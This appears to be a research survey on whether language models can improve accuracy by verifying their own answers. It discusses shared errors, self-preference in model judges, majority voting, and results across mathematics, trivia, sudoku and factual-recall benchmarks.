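The verifier accepts 46% of answers whether the popular answer is right or wrong, so you can't tell from its overall acceptance rate whether the filter is helping. When the popular answer is right, it accepts 60% of the correct answers (t) and 25% of the wrong ones (φ). When the popular answer is wrong, t falls to 30% and φ rises to 53%, so t is below φ.

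The gap on a benchmark therefore depends on how many of its questions have a popular wrong answer. On a benchmark with only the first two cases in the table, the gap would be positive as long as fewer than about 64% of the questions had a popular wrong answer.

If the correct answer is the most common one, no p_a exceeds p_c, so Σ p_a² is at most p_c and the gap can't be negative. A more common wrong answer doesn't always make the gap negative, as the case of the two close rivals shows. The gap also depends on how much the wrong attempts agree. A model that is right 30% of the time gains 26 points if its errors are spread over seven answers, but loses 10 if most of its errors are the same answer.

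In this model, the largest possible loss on one question is about 15 points, when 26% of the attempts are correct and all the others agree on a single wrong answer. The possible gain is much larger, because scattered wrong answers rarely match a second attempt. Real verifiers also see the proposed solution, so they may do better than the model by catching arithmetic errors, or worse by accepting a wrong solution because it is fluent.

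### Majority voting as the extreme case

A stricter verifier could solve the question several times and accept an answer only if every attempt matched it. If it requires k matches, each answer's share after filtering is proportional to p_a^(k+1). As k grows, only the most common answer survives, as in a majority vote over many samples, so accuracy approaches 100% if that answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. For the two close rivals, accuracy starts at 40%, rises to 44% with one required match, then falls to 41% with two, 38% with three, and toward zero as k grows further.

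*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of. It takes the success of earlier self-improvement methods as evidence that these are often the model's best responses. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derived a condition for when sharpening helps. They raise the probability of each complete response to a power α, rescale, and show that accuracy P changes at the rate

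dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, both measured under the sharpened distribution. If each answer corresponds to exactly one response, α = 2 gives the shared-error model. In practice many differently worded solutions lead to the same answer, so a likely solution and a popular answer are not quite the same thing.

Xiao and colleagues also tested how much the effect varies between questions. They gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model 20 competition problems, using powers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem reached perfect accuracy at a power of 2, while another did best at 16. Using the best single power for all the problems gave an average accuracy 13 points lower than using the best power for each problem.

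Popular wrong answers are common enough on hard questions to make voting harmful. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. It also reports that neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each token predicted which problems voting would hurt. Under the shared-error model, agreement should fail as a predictor because the samples agree just as much when the popular answer is wrong.

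Letting the generator reason can make its wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' weights, over five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. In the shared-error model, this lowers the gap for a given accuracy. The overall harm was smaller than this mechanism alone would predict, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the sampled answers varied by a factor of 2.7. In one case, a higher log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

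A strict cutoff on label scores could act like a majority vote. If a verifier scored answers by their popularity, the most common answer would fill the top fifth whenever its share was at least 20%. This would fit Song and colleagues' observation that label verification pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%. But voting usually helps on mathematics, as it did for the three Qwen3 models on competition problems, so popularity alone would probably have given Qwen-1.5 14B a positive gap on school mathematics instead of −5.61 points. A majority vote over the 128 answers that Song and colleagues drew for each question would test this. If the vote beats the model's accuracy of 63.9%, the label scores must have favoured wrong answers for some reason besides their popularity.

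### Does a second attempt repeat the error?

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, came close to testing the shared-error model directly. They took 1,503 wrong answers from six models that answer questions about medical images, and had the same model solve each question again with its earlier answer hidden. The second attempt was correct in 8.3% of cases, repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 75.7%, and made a different error or reached no clear answer in 16.0%. Since the model couldn't see its earlier answer, the repetition can't come from deference to it.

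The second attempt was almost useless as a verifier. It accepted between 83% and 95% of the wrong answers on the five datasets, and nearly the same share of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was between 50.0% and 54.8%, where 50% is chance.

A model repeats some errors every time it answers a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer with greedy decoding and in 15 random samples. They counted these errors in Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

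Tan and colleagues then tested P(True), which is close to label verification. Its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 lower for self-consistent errors than for other errors in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, it fell from 0.67 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Errors that recur in every sample pull the gap towards zero but cannot make it negative. In the shared-error model, negative contributions to the gap come from questions that usually get the same wrong answer and occasionally get the right one.

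### Leniency, hard errors and a preference for one's own

A model might accept its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when verifying as it did when generating, but a high acceptance rate for such answers could also have other causes. Comparing how several models judge one another's answers can help separate these causes.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
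| General leniency | The verifier accepts most wrong answers, whoever wrote them | Moves it towards zero |
| Hard errors | Other verifiers also accept this generator's wrong answers | Makes it small, or negative if the errors look better than the correct answers |
| Preference for its own answers | The verifier accepts its own wrong answers more often than its leniency and their difficulty would predict | Lowers it only if the preference is stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones |

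In self-verification, every candidate answer is the model's own. If a preference for its own answers adds the same amount to the log-odds of every candidate, it acts like an option prior, and a quantile cutoff keeps the same answers as it would without the preference. So evidence that models favour their own answers does not by itself explain a negative gap.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains good examples of the first two causes. Mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for proofs. Pandit and colleagues then ran 29 verifiers on the same steps. The weakest verifiers showed general leniency, accepting nearly every step.

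Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of wrong steps when judging Gemini's solutions, so Gemini probably missed its own errors because they were hard to catch, not because it preferred its own work. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude's errors easiest to catch. If models strongly preferred their own errors, Claude would have caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions.

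Gemini also accepted more of its own correct steps (92.9%) than of GPT-5's (85.1%), and accepting more correct steps tends to raise the gap. On most problems, each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. A verifier that accepted every step would score the share of steps that are correct. Where that share is at least half, a verifier that scores higher must accept correct steps at a higher rate than incorrect ones (t > φ). These rates describe steps within one solution, so they do not give the gap between whole answers to a question.

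### Measuring the preference for one's own errors

Jin and colleagues separated the three causes statistically. Each of their six models judged the wrong answers of all six, with the author's identity hidden, for a total of 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

log-odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own answer

The verifier term measures how lenient the verifier is, and the generator term measures how hard the generator's errors are to catch. The last term applies only when a model judges its own answer. Other terms adjust for the question and for how each verifier treats it.

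All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as the other terms would predict. If the acceptance rate would otherwise be 50%, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises it to 70% and one of 8.53 raises it to 90%. This is strong evidence that leniency and hard errors are not the whole explanation, at least for these models and tasks. Jin and colleagues mention shared blind spots and the style of the answers as possible causes of the preference, but this result does not show why it exists.

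The follow-up test is more informative about the gap. It used 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to compare each verifier's preference for its own correct answers with its preference for its own wrong ones. After adjustment, models accepted their own correct answers at a rate about 10.5 points higher, on average, than other models' correct answers. For wrong answers the difference was about 17.6 points. Only the 7.1 points by which the second preference exceeds the first reduce the difference between t and φ. The 95% confidence interval for this effect is 2.2 to 12.0 points, so the average effect is probably real, but the estimates for individual models range from −7 to +26 points and are too noisy to show which models have it.

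Even so, these verifiers did no worse than chance. With ordinary self-verification, they accepted roughly 71% of their wrong answers, but their average balanced accuracy on the five datasets was between 52.0% and 59.7%, so their acceptance rate for correct answers (t) was 4 to 19 points higher than for wrong ones (φ). These rates do not determine the generation-verification gap, because they are pooled across questions and the main test used one answer per question.

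### How much is only a hard question?

A model's preference for its own answers can look much larger when it compares them with another model's. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked 11 models to compare their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 86% of cases on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and in 73% on MMLU. More accurate models tended to do this more often, but the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly the hardest ones, where it is also least able to recognize the right answer.

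Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges favor their own wrong answers because they wrote them. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge still voted against the correct one. If it did so just as often, its original votes did not show a preference for its own work. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

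After Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the control, most models had no clear preference for their own wrong answers on MATH500. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, with an excess of 20.0 percentage points, though it had only 20 wrong answers to judge. On MMLU, seven of 11 models still had a significant preference, including Llama-3.3-70B with an excess of 23.3 points.

This control does not rule out shared error. If two models make the same mistake, a judge that shares it will accept both wrong answers, and the subtraction removes the effect. The 89.6% therefore includes errors common to several models as well as uncertainty. The judge's failure usually does not depend on which model wrote the wrong answer, but this doesn't show that the judge is guessing at random.

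Roytburg and colleagues also ran a version in which the other model had reached the same wrong answer, so that only the reasoning or wording differed. Averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, eight of the 11 judges had no preference for their own solution or slightly preferred the other model's. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still favoured their own by 13, 12 and 8 points. A shared belief in the final answer can't explain those three results, because both solutions gave the same answer. Something about the text, such as its style or particular steps, must have mattered.

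Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This suggests that many such errors are specific to a model, although the criterion is strict, and a larger model should make fewer errors anyway.

In most of these comparisons, the judges used by Roytburg and colleagues answered with only a letter. Pandit and colleagues let their verifiers reason at length first, so models can accept their own errors without a multiple-choice format. Reasoning can help a model find a mistake, but the model can also repeat the mistake step by step.

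### Verifiers from the same family

Lu and colleagues, whose verifiers also reasoned before each verdict, compared self-verification with verification by models of the same family and of other families. Verifier gain, which pools answers across questions, was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when it judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. The prompt described every solution as a student's answer, so this pattern did not require a model to know which solutions were its own.

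Part of the difference comes from whose answers the models judged. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the best solvers, so the answers they judged from other families were usually less accurate than their own. Less accurate answers leave more room for improvement, and their errors tend to be easier to catch. Verifier gain would therefore be higher across families even if a strong verifier judged its own answers the same way as other models' answers. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every verifier the same wrong answers.

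Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the lists for 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 pairs from different families. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose among pairs from different families, but gains within families were too small to show a strong trend.

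A second version of the analysis measured similarity by the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. False positives again rose with similarity, both across and within families. Verifier gain fell with similarity across families (slope −0.183) but rose very slightly within them (slope +0.043). Similarity therefore seems more robustly linked to false positives than to verifier gain.

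This correlation cannot establish that similarity is the cause. Two strong models often produce similar solutions because both are right, and strong generators also make errors that are harder to catch. Lu and colleagues left self-verification out of the analysis because it gave only one data point per model, so applying the trend to a model that judges itself is an extrapolation.

### Reasoning training and checks already made

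Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions to study reasoning post-training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's problem-solving. Average accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After this training, the models accepted more of their own correct solutions but also more of their own wrong ones, and their verifier gain on their own solutions fell. Their verifier gain on solutions from other model families rose.

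Training could have raised the false positive rate without making the models worse at judging any particular error. Suppose a base model makes 60 errors, and the verifier rejects the 40 obvious ones and accepts the 20 subtle ones. Its false positive rate is 33%. If training eliminates the obvious errors, the rate rises to 100%, even though the verifier would judge every solution as before. Comparing the base and trained verifiers on the same wrong answers would show whether their judgment had changed.

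Training may also have taught the newer models to check their work while solving, which is Lu and colleagues' own explanation for the small gains. The phrase count behind this explanation is a rough measure, because a single "wait", "mistake" or "I missed" was enough, whether or not the model then found and corrected an error.

The explanation is still plausible. Suppose half of a model's first drafts are correct, and its internal check passes all of these and 40% of the wrong ones. If the model starts again whenever the check fails, 71% of its finished answers will be correct. A separate verification step that makes the same judgments will accept every finished answer, so the gap will be zero. If the second check instead had an independent 60% chance of catching each remaining error, accuracy would rise to 86%, for a gap of 15 points. Internal checking can therefore remove the benefit of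 a repeated check, but it can't make the gap negative unless the later check accepts the remaining wrong answers more often than the correct ones.

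## Which tasks leave a verifier little to add?

Checking an answer can raise accuracy only if the check uses something the first attempt missed. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A school mathematics solution has no such test, but a verifier can look for a slip in the steps. The answer to "Who wrote this novel?" is just a name, and nothing in the name shows whether it is right. Checking it requires knowing who wrote the novel, and a model that knows this would probably have given the right name in the first place.

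### Trivia answers

Song and colleagues tested this reasoning on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. They used the same 21 base models and the same label prompt as for school mathematics, and counted an answer as correct if it matched an accepted answer. The table compares the two benchmarks for seven of the models, with gaps in percentage points.

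| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap, top 20% | Trivia gap, fixed 0.8 | Mathematics gap, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 21.2% | −1.15 | −1.07 | +7.42 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 26.8% | −1.99 | −1.21 | −5.61 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 40.0% | −0.75 | +0.32 | +4.75 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | +0.79 | −0.05 | +4.66 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | +0.28 | −0.05 | +2.38 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 45.1% | +0.44 | −0.37 | +6.77 |
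| Yi-1.5 9B | 25.9% | +0.21 | +0.61 | +7.50 |

Of the 42 trivia results (21 models at two cutoffs), 36 are within one point of zero, and the other six are losses of more than one point. The largest gain is 0.79 points. With the top 20% of answers, the average gap is −0.14 points, compared with +3.6 on mathematics. Since the models and the prompt were the same, something about the task or its answers must account for most of the difference.

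The loss of 1.99 points for Qwen-1.5 14B is too large to be noise. It is about six standard errors below zero with the 20-point spread assumed earlier for mathematics, and would still be three below with a 40-point spread. This model also had the largest top-20% loss on mathematics, so its label scores, rather than the trivia task, may explain part of the loss. Llama-2 13B lost more, 2.31 points at the fixed cutoff, but its listed accuracy of 41.0% is far above the 29.1% listed for the 70B version, so those entries may contain a mistake.

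Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a trivia question only if its training included the fact, and that verification therefore adds little. Their near-zero gap on Natural Questions is consistent with this, but it could also mean that the verifier rarely had both right and wrong answers to choose from. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, and Natural Questions may be easier. But Song and colleagues drew only 128 answers per question, at a lower temperature, and both choices make a mix of right and wrong answers less likely.

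The grading may also have hidden some gains. Gekhman and colleagues point out that matching an answer against a list can misclassify correct answers that are worded differently or are more or less specific than expected. A verifier that prefers a fuller version of a correct name would then appear to prefer a wrong answer. Song and colleagues report only label verification for trivia, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model that reasoned before judging would have done better.

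### Sudoku: easy to check, for some models

Song and colleagues also tested sudoku, using 288 puzzles on 4×4 grids, each with a single solution. To check a finished grid, a model has to confirm that every row, column and quadrant contains the digits 1 to 4 and that the starting digits are unchanged. The models reasoned in writing both when solving and when checking, so a multiple-choice verdict can't explain any failure.

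Only three of the 21 base models gained more than one point. The table shows the largest model in each family.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | +1.23 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | +16.99 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | −0.86 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | +5.50 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | −1.75 |

Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8% and that of its instruction-tuned version from 8.2% to 31.1%. Qwen-1.5 72B gained only 1.23 points, or three or four more puzzles out of 288.

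Filtering did not help every large model. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B solved the puzzles about equally often, but filtering halved Llama-3's accuracy and quadrupled Llama-3.1's. For Llama-2 70B, the filter removed nearly every correct solution. A check that is easy in theory therefore helps only a model that can carry it out, and how often a model solves the puzzles is a poor guide to whether it can.

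The results for the smaller models are harder to interpret. A model with 1% accuracy averages about 1.3 correct solutions in 128 attempts at a puzzle. If every puzzle were equally hard for it, a perfect verifier would find a correct solution to about 72% of them. If the model always solved the same 1% of puzzles and never solved the rest, no verifier could improve its accuracy. Song and colleagues don't report how the correct solutions were distributed, so some of the near-zero gaps may be weak evidence about the models' ability to check solutions.

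Their explanation is that checking a sudoku takes some reasoning and planning, even with the rules in the prompt, and that models have probably seen many checked mathematics solutions in pretraining but few checked sudokus. They acknowledge that they developed most of this analysis after seeing the results. If it is right, familiarity with a kind of check can matter more than its computational difficulty.

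### Nine benchmarks in two groups

Lu and colleagues plotted verifier accuracy against answer accuracy for nine benchmarks, which fell into two groups. At a given answer accuracy, verifiers were more accurate on GSM8K, AIME, sudoku and the logic puzzle 3SAT than on matrix multiplication, commonsense questions, graduate-level science questions and two sets of MMLU exam questions. Verifier gain was also higher in the first group.

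When models checked their own answers, verifier gain was small on all nine benchmarks and unrelated to how easy the benchmark was to solve. Gains rose with answer accuracy only when the answers came from other models. Lu and colleagues say their result confirms that models can self-improve on sudoku but not on factual recall, although most of the models in Song and colleagues' sudoku test failed to improve.

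They explain part of the grouping by computational complexity: solving sudoku and 3SAT takes exponential time, while checking a solution takes only polynomial time. But their puzzles were too small for this to matter much. A 3SAT problem asks for true or false values that satisfy every clause in a formula, where a clause such as "a or not b or d" needs only one true part. The formulas had at most eight variables and eight clauses. If each clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8, and satisfies eight random clauses with probability of about

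(7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34

Guessing would solve even the longest formulas about a third of the time. The sudokus were also easy, with only 12 of the 81 cells blank. Verification more likely worked well because the check consists of short, separate steps that a model can write down one after another.

Checking a matrix product can take less work than computing it, although Lu and colleagues say there is no comparable shortcut for this task. A randomized test called Freivalds' algorithm needs only 16 multiplications per run for a 4×4 product. To test whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so a few repetitions catch nearly all errors. A verifier that doesn't use this test has to recalculate all 16 entries, which takes 64 multiplications, as many as the generator needs.

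Multiple-choice exam questions remove another possible advantage of verification. The generator already chooses from a few given answers, so giving a short verdict doesn't make the verifier's task simpler. The verifier usually has to work out which option is right before it can reject a wrong one, which means answering the question again.

The grouping is good evidence that tasks differ, but because verifier gain pools questions, it doesn't give the size of the generation-verification gap on any of them.

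### Can a model recognize a fact that it cannot recall?

Davidson and colleagues challenge the idea that verification adds nothing to factual knowledge. In *The Future of Facts*, published in May 2026, they compare how often a model gives the right answer when asked directly with how well it judges answers that someone else proposes:

verification score = (1 − α) · P(accept the true answer) + α · P(reject a plausible wrong answer)

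Here α is the chance that the proposed answer is wrong. They set it to 0.5 in their experiments, which makes the score equal to balanced accuracy. Their factual gap is the verification score minus accuracy on direct questions. They also define a version in which a model judges its own answers, but do not test whether selecting among those answers improves accuracy.

To control how often a model had seen a fact, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. All eight learned to verify the facts before they could reliably produce them. In most of the models, this gap closed with more training. Further training on unrelated facts opened it again, because the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

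A fact can therefore be in one of three states, depending on how well the training data covered it. With too little coverage, the model can neither produce nor verify the fact. With somewhat more, it can verify the fact but not produce it, and with enough, it can do both. This contradicts the strong form of Song and colleagues' explanation, in which a model can either do both or do neither.

But the order may depend on the kind of model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found that verification emerged late in pretraining, long after a model could complete a sentence with the right fact. Davidson and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which could already answer questions about whether a statement was correct. Song and colleagues' base models may have lacked this ability.

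Davidson and colleagues tested whether the pattern held in much larger models by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by changing the prices by up to 2%, the scores by up to 10 points, or two of the five lottery numbers. The table shows averages across the three topics, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

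| Model | Right when asked directly | Accepts true statement | Accepts wrong statement | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | +28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | +33 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | +39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | +18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | +20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | +31 |

The last column is misleading. GPT-5.4 nano has the largest reported gap, but its balanced accuracy is only 39%, which is worse than guessing. The gap is large because the model got none of the direct questions right, often by declining to answer. These figures also omit Davidson and colleagues' correction for chance, but applying it wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the corrected verification score can't exceed 50% while accuracy can reach 100%.

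Five of the six models accepted true statements much more often than false ones, so they could recognize many facts they did not reliably produce. As expected, the models did best on stock prices, which receive the most coverage, and on recent events, and worst on lottery numbers. More reasoning effort barely changed accuracy on direct questions, which makes sense if the answers depend on memory rather than calculation.

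The wrong statements in the experiment were random changes to true ones, not answers GPT-5.4 had given, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that the model would accept its own right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. If it did, filtering would raise accuracy on a question from 45% to about 65%.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because training had covered the facts well enough for the models to produce and verify them equally well. But the Qwen-2 models' overall accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%, and it should have been far higher if training had covered most of the facts that well.

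A mixture of well-learned and barely learned facts fits better. Qwen-2 72B could have learned about 40% of the answers thoroughly and almost none of the rest. Its overall accuracy would then be moderate, but filtering could make a difference on only a few questions.

The two definitions can also give opposite results for the same fact. If a model always recognizes the right answer but never produces it, Davidson and colleagues' gap is as large as possible, while the generation-verification gap is zero because the batch contains no correct answer to keep. Gekhman and colleagues found real cases of this. They trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts.

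Results from the same classifier suggest that the null result on trivia is partly due to the label score. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question. The classifier did about 40% better, in relative terms, than scores based on token probabilities, including P(True). Choosing the answer it ranked highest gave 12% higher accuracy than greedy decoding, also in relative terms. So the three models held information about their own factual answers that their token probabilities did not fully reflect. But the classifier learned from about 2,000 questions with known answers, which a model judging itself without outside help does not have.

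The evidence shows that label verification added almost nothing for the base models that Song and colleagues tested, not that facts cannot be verified. Models can recognize some facts better than they can recall them, but filtering helps only when the right answer appears among the samples and the verifier scores it above the model's wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues did not test either condition.

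### Plausible wrong answers

A verifier's performance depends heavily on which wrong answers it sees. Suppose a model assigns Sydney a slightly higher probability than Canberra of being the capital of Australia, and Vienna almost none. Given Canberra and Vienna, it will choose correctly. But its own samples will mostly be Sydney and Canberra, and the same probabilities will then lead it to choose Sydney.

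Self-verification always involves this kind of selection, because the errors a model samples most often are ones it rates as plausible. Gekhman and colleagues accounted for this in their test by using the model's own samples, since random names would be easy to rule out as answers to a question about someone's spouse.

Davidson and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong answer's plausibility with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. When the answer was no, the song was either a random one from the top ten or one that had held the same rank in a nearby week. Models rejected songs from nearby weeks significantly less often than random ones, and the difference was largest for songs from the week just before or after. A model with only approximate information about when a song was popular can reject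 an unrelated song but has trouble rejecting one from a nearby week.

Jiang and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced models' own errors with implausible answers. Plausible errors can also make stronger generators harder to check. When Song and colleagues tested separate generators and verifiers, the gap for a given verifier shrank as the generator became more capable, which they attribute to errors that are harder to detect. However, they measured absolute gaps, so the smaller room for improvement may also have contributed.

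A model that finds its wrong answers plausible will tend to accept too many of them. *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (2023) reports that models judged far more of their factual answers correct than actually were. This leniency alone doesn't make the gap negative.

### Tests that supply the right answer

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu, Dziri and colleagues (2023) argued that models can be better at producing good answers than at recognizing them. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. In one test, the models and people answered freely, and human judges decided whether their answers were acceptable. In the other, the models and people picked the correct answer from a prepared list. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse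 at picking them.

This doesn't mean the models had a negative generation-verification gap. West and colleagues compared models with people, so a model could pick answers more accurately than it wrote them and still count as evidence for the paradox. Every list also contained a correct answer, and the wrong answers did not come from the model's own attempts at the same question.

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the wrong answers it was shown. It picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were summaries of other articles. With harder alternatives, its accuracy fell to 19%, which is below chance for any list of five or fewer options. West and colleagues made the harder alternatives by swapping up to two names or other details in the article for others of the same type, then having GPT-4 summarize the altered version. These summaries read well but contained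 subtle errors. People remained accurate with both kinds of alternatives.

The fall to 19% may partly reflect a preference for GPT-4's style. People wrote the correct summaries, and GPT-4 wrote the harder wrong ones. Human judges in the same study often preferred GPT-4's responses for their detail and elegant style, and GPT-4 may have too. Having one model write all the summaries would separate this preference from a failure to notice the errors.

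A test with prepared answers can overstate or understate the gap. The model can get a perfect score when the test supplies a correct answer it would never have produced, even though filtering its own answers would achieve nothing. It can also fail because the test includes misleading wrong answers that it would rarely write, even though it would be good at filtering its own attempts.

West and colleagues came closer to testing self-verification with a different set of tasks. They asked GPT-4 to write text under strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, and then asked it whether its own text met them. GPT-4 was often better at judging than at writing, as expected when checking consists of counting words and comparing a few of them. But they report the accuracy of its judgments, which can be high even when the generation-verification gap is zero.

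## Which changes to the verifier make the gap positive?

The simplest fix for Qwen-1.5 14B, the clearest case of a harmful label filter, was to have the model justify its verdict before giving it. The gap was −5.61 points with the top 20% of label scores and +1.79 points with a binary reasoned verdict. Other fixes combine several verifiers, use a few labelled answers, or train the verifier. They add different things to the label score, so they can repair different failures.

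### Reasoning before the verdict

A label score comes from one run of the network over the prompt. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before the verdict. To reject a wrong answer to the egg problem, the model has to find 3 × 12, subtract 5 and compare the result with the proposed answer within those layers. If the model writes a justification first, it runs the network again for every token, and each run can use the tokens already written. Once the justification contains "36 − 5 = 31", the model only has to compare 31 with the proposed answer.

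*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined the probabilities of a judge's verdict words for signs of doubt and concluded that, after written reasoning, the verdict token only repeats a decision already made in the text. A preference for the word "Correct" should therefore usually matter less when the verifier writes out its reasoning first, although the reasoning can have its own biases.

Early commitment can also make a verifier less accurate, which may explain why label verification often gave Song and colleagues the larger gap where it worked. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked four models to score pairs of responses from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. Explanations concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each response separately on a benchmark with known preferences,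 its probability-weighted average score picked the better response 79.3% of the time without explanations and 72.7% with them. Using only the most likely score narrowed the difference, with accuracies of 72.2% and 69.6%, because much of the advantage came from small differences between probabilities. These judges rated the quality of other models' responses, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure a gap.

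A binary verdict loses even more detail. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and its written check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to 56%, and the filter can't be made stricter because all the accepted answers have the same score. Averaging several verdicts per answer would help rank the answers only if the verdicts varied. When Song and colleagues drew 64 binary verdicts on each answer, the larger models gave the same verdict nearly every time for most answers.

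The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small models as judges, comparing verdicts of at most 10 tokens with reasoned verdicts of up to 8,192 tokens. Eight models judged mathematics more accurately with the short verdict, and eight judged general reasoning tasks more accurately with the long one. With the long verdict, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. But these judges saw the reference answer, which reduces much of the mathematics to comparing two numbers. A self-verifier has to find the number itself, so short verdicts may not have the same advantage in self-verification.

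Showing a verifier the reasoning behind an answer can have the opposite effect from having it write its own. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-8B judge accepted 63.8% of answers without a reasoning chain and 93.6% of the same answers with one. The reported error rates imply that 35.6% of all the answers were correct, compared with 42.3% of those accepted without the chain and 37.6% of those accepted with it. Verifier gain therefore fell from 6.7 to 2.0 points. Hiding the chain might help where the chain mostly makes an answer more persuasive, but in mathematics this would also hide the steps where errors can be found.

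Some of the benefit of a written verdict could come from not forcing the model to give its verdict in the first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs of responses for which Qwen3 judges would not have begun with a verdict. When the verdict was read from the first token anyway, the judges picked the same position in both orders 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when they wrote out their responses. Yet over all pairs, accuracy differed between the two methods by more than a percentage point in only three of ten conditions. The judges were close to chance on the difficult pairs with either method, so removing the position bias improved their accuracy little.

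Changing which tokens count towards the verdict matters even less. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, a loose search for words starting with "no" matches 765 tokens, including "November". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared loose matching with exact matching and found that AUROC changed by at most 0.0011.

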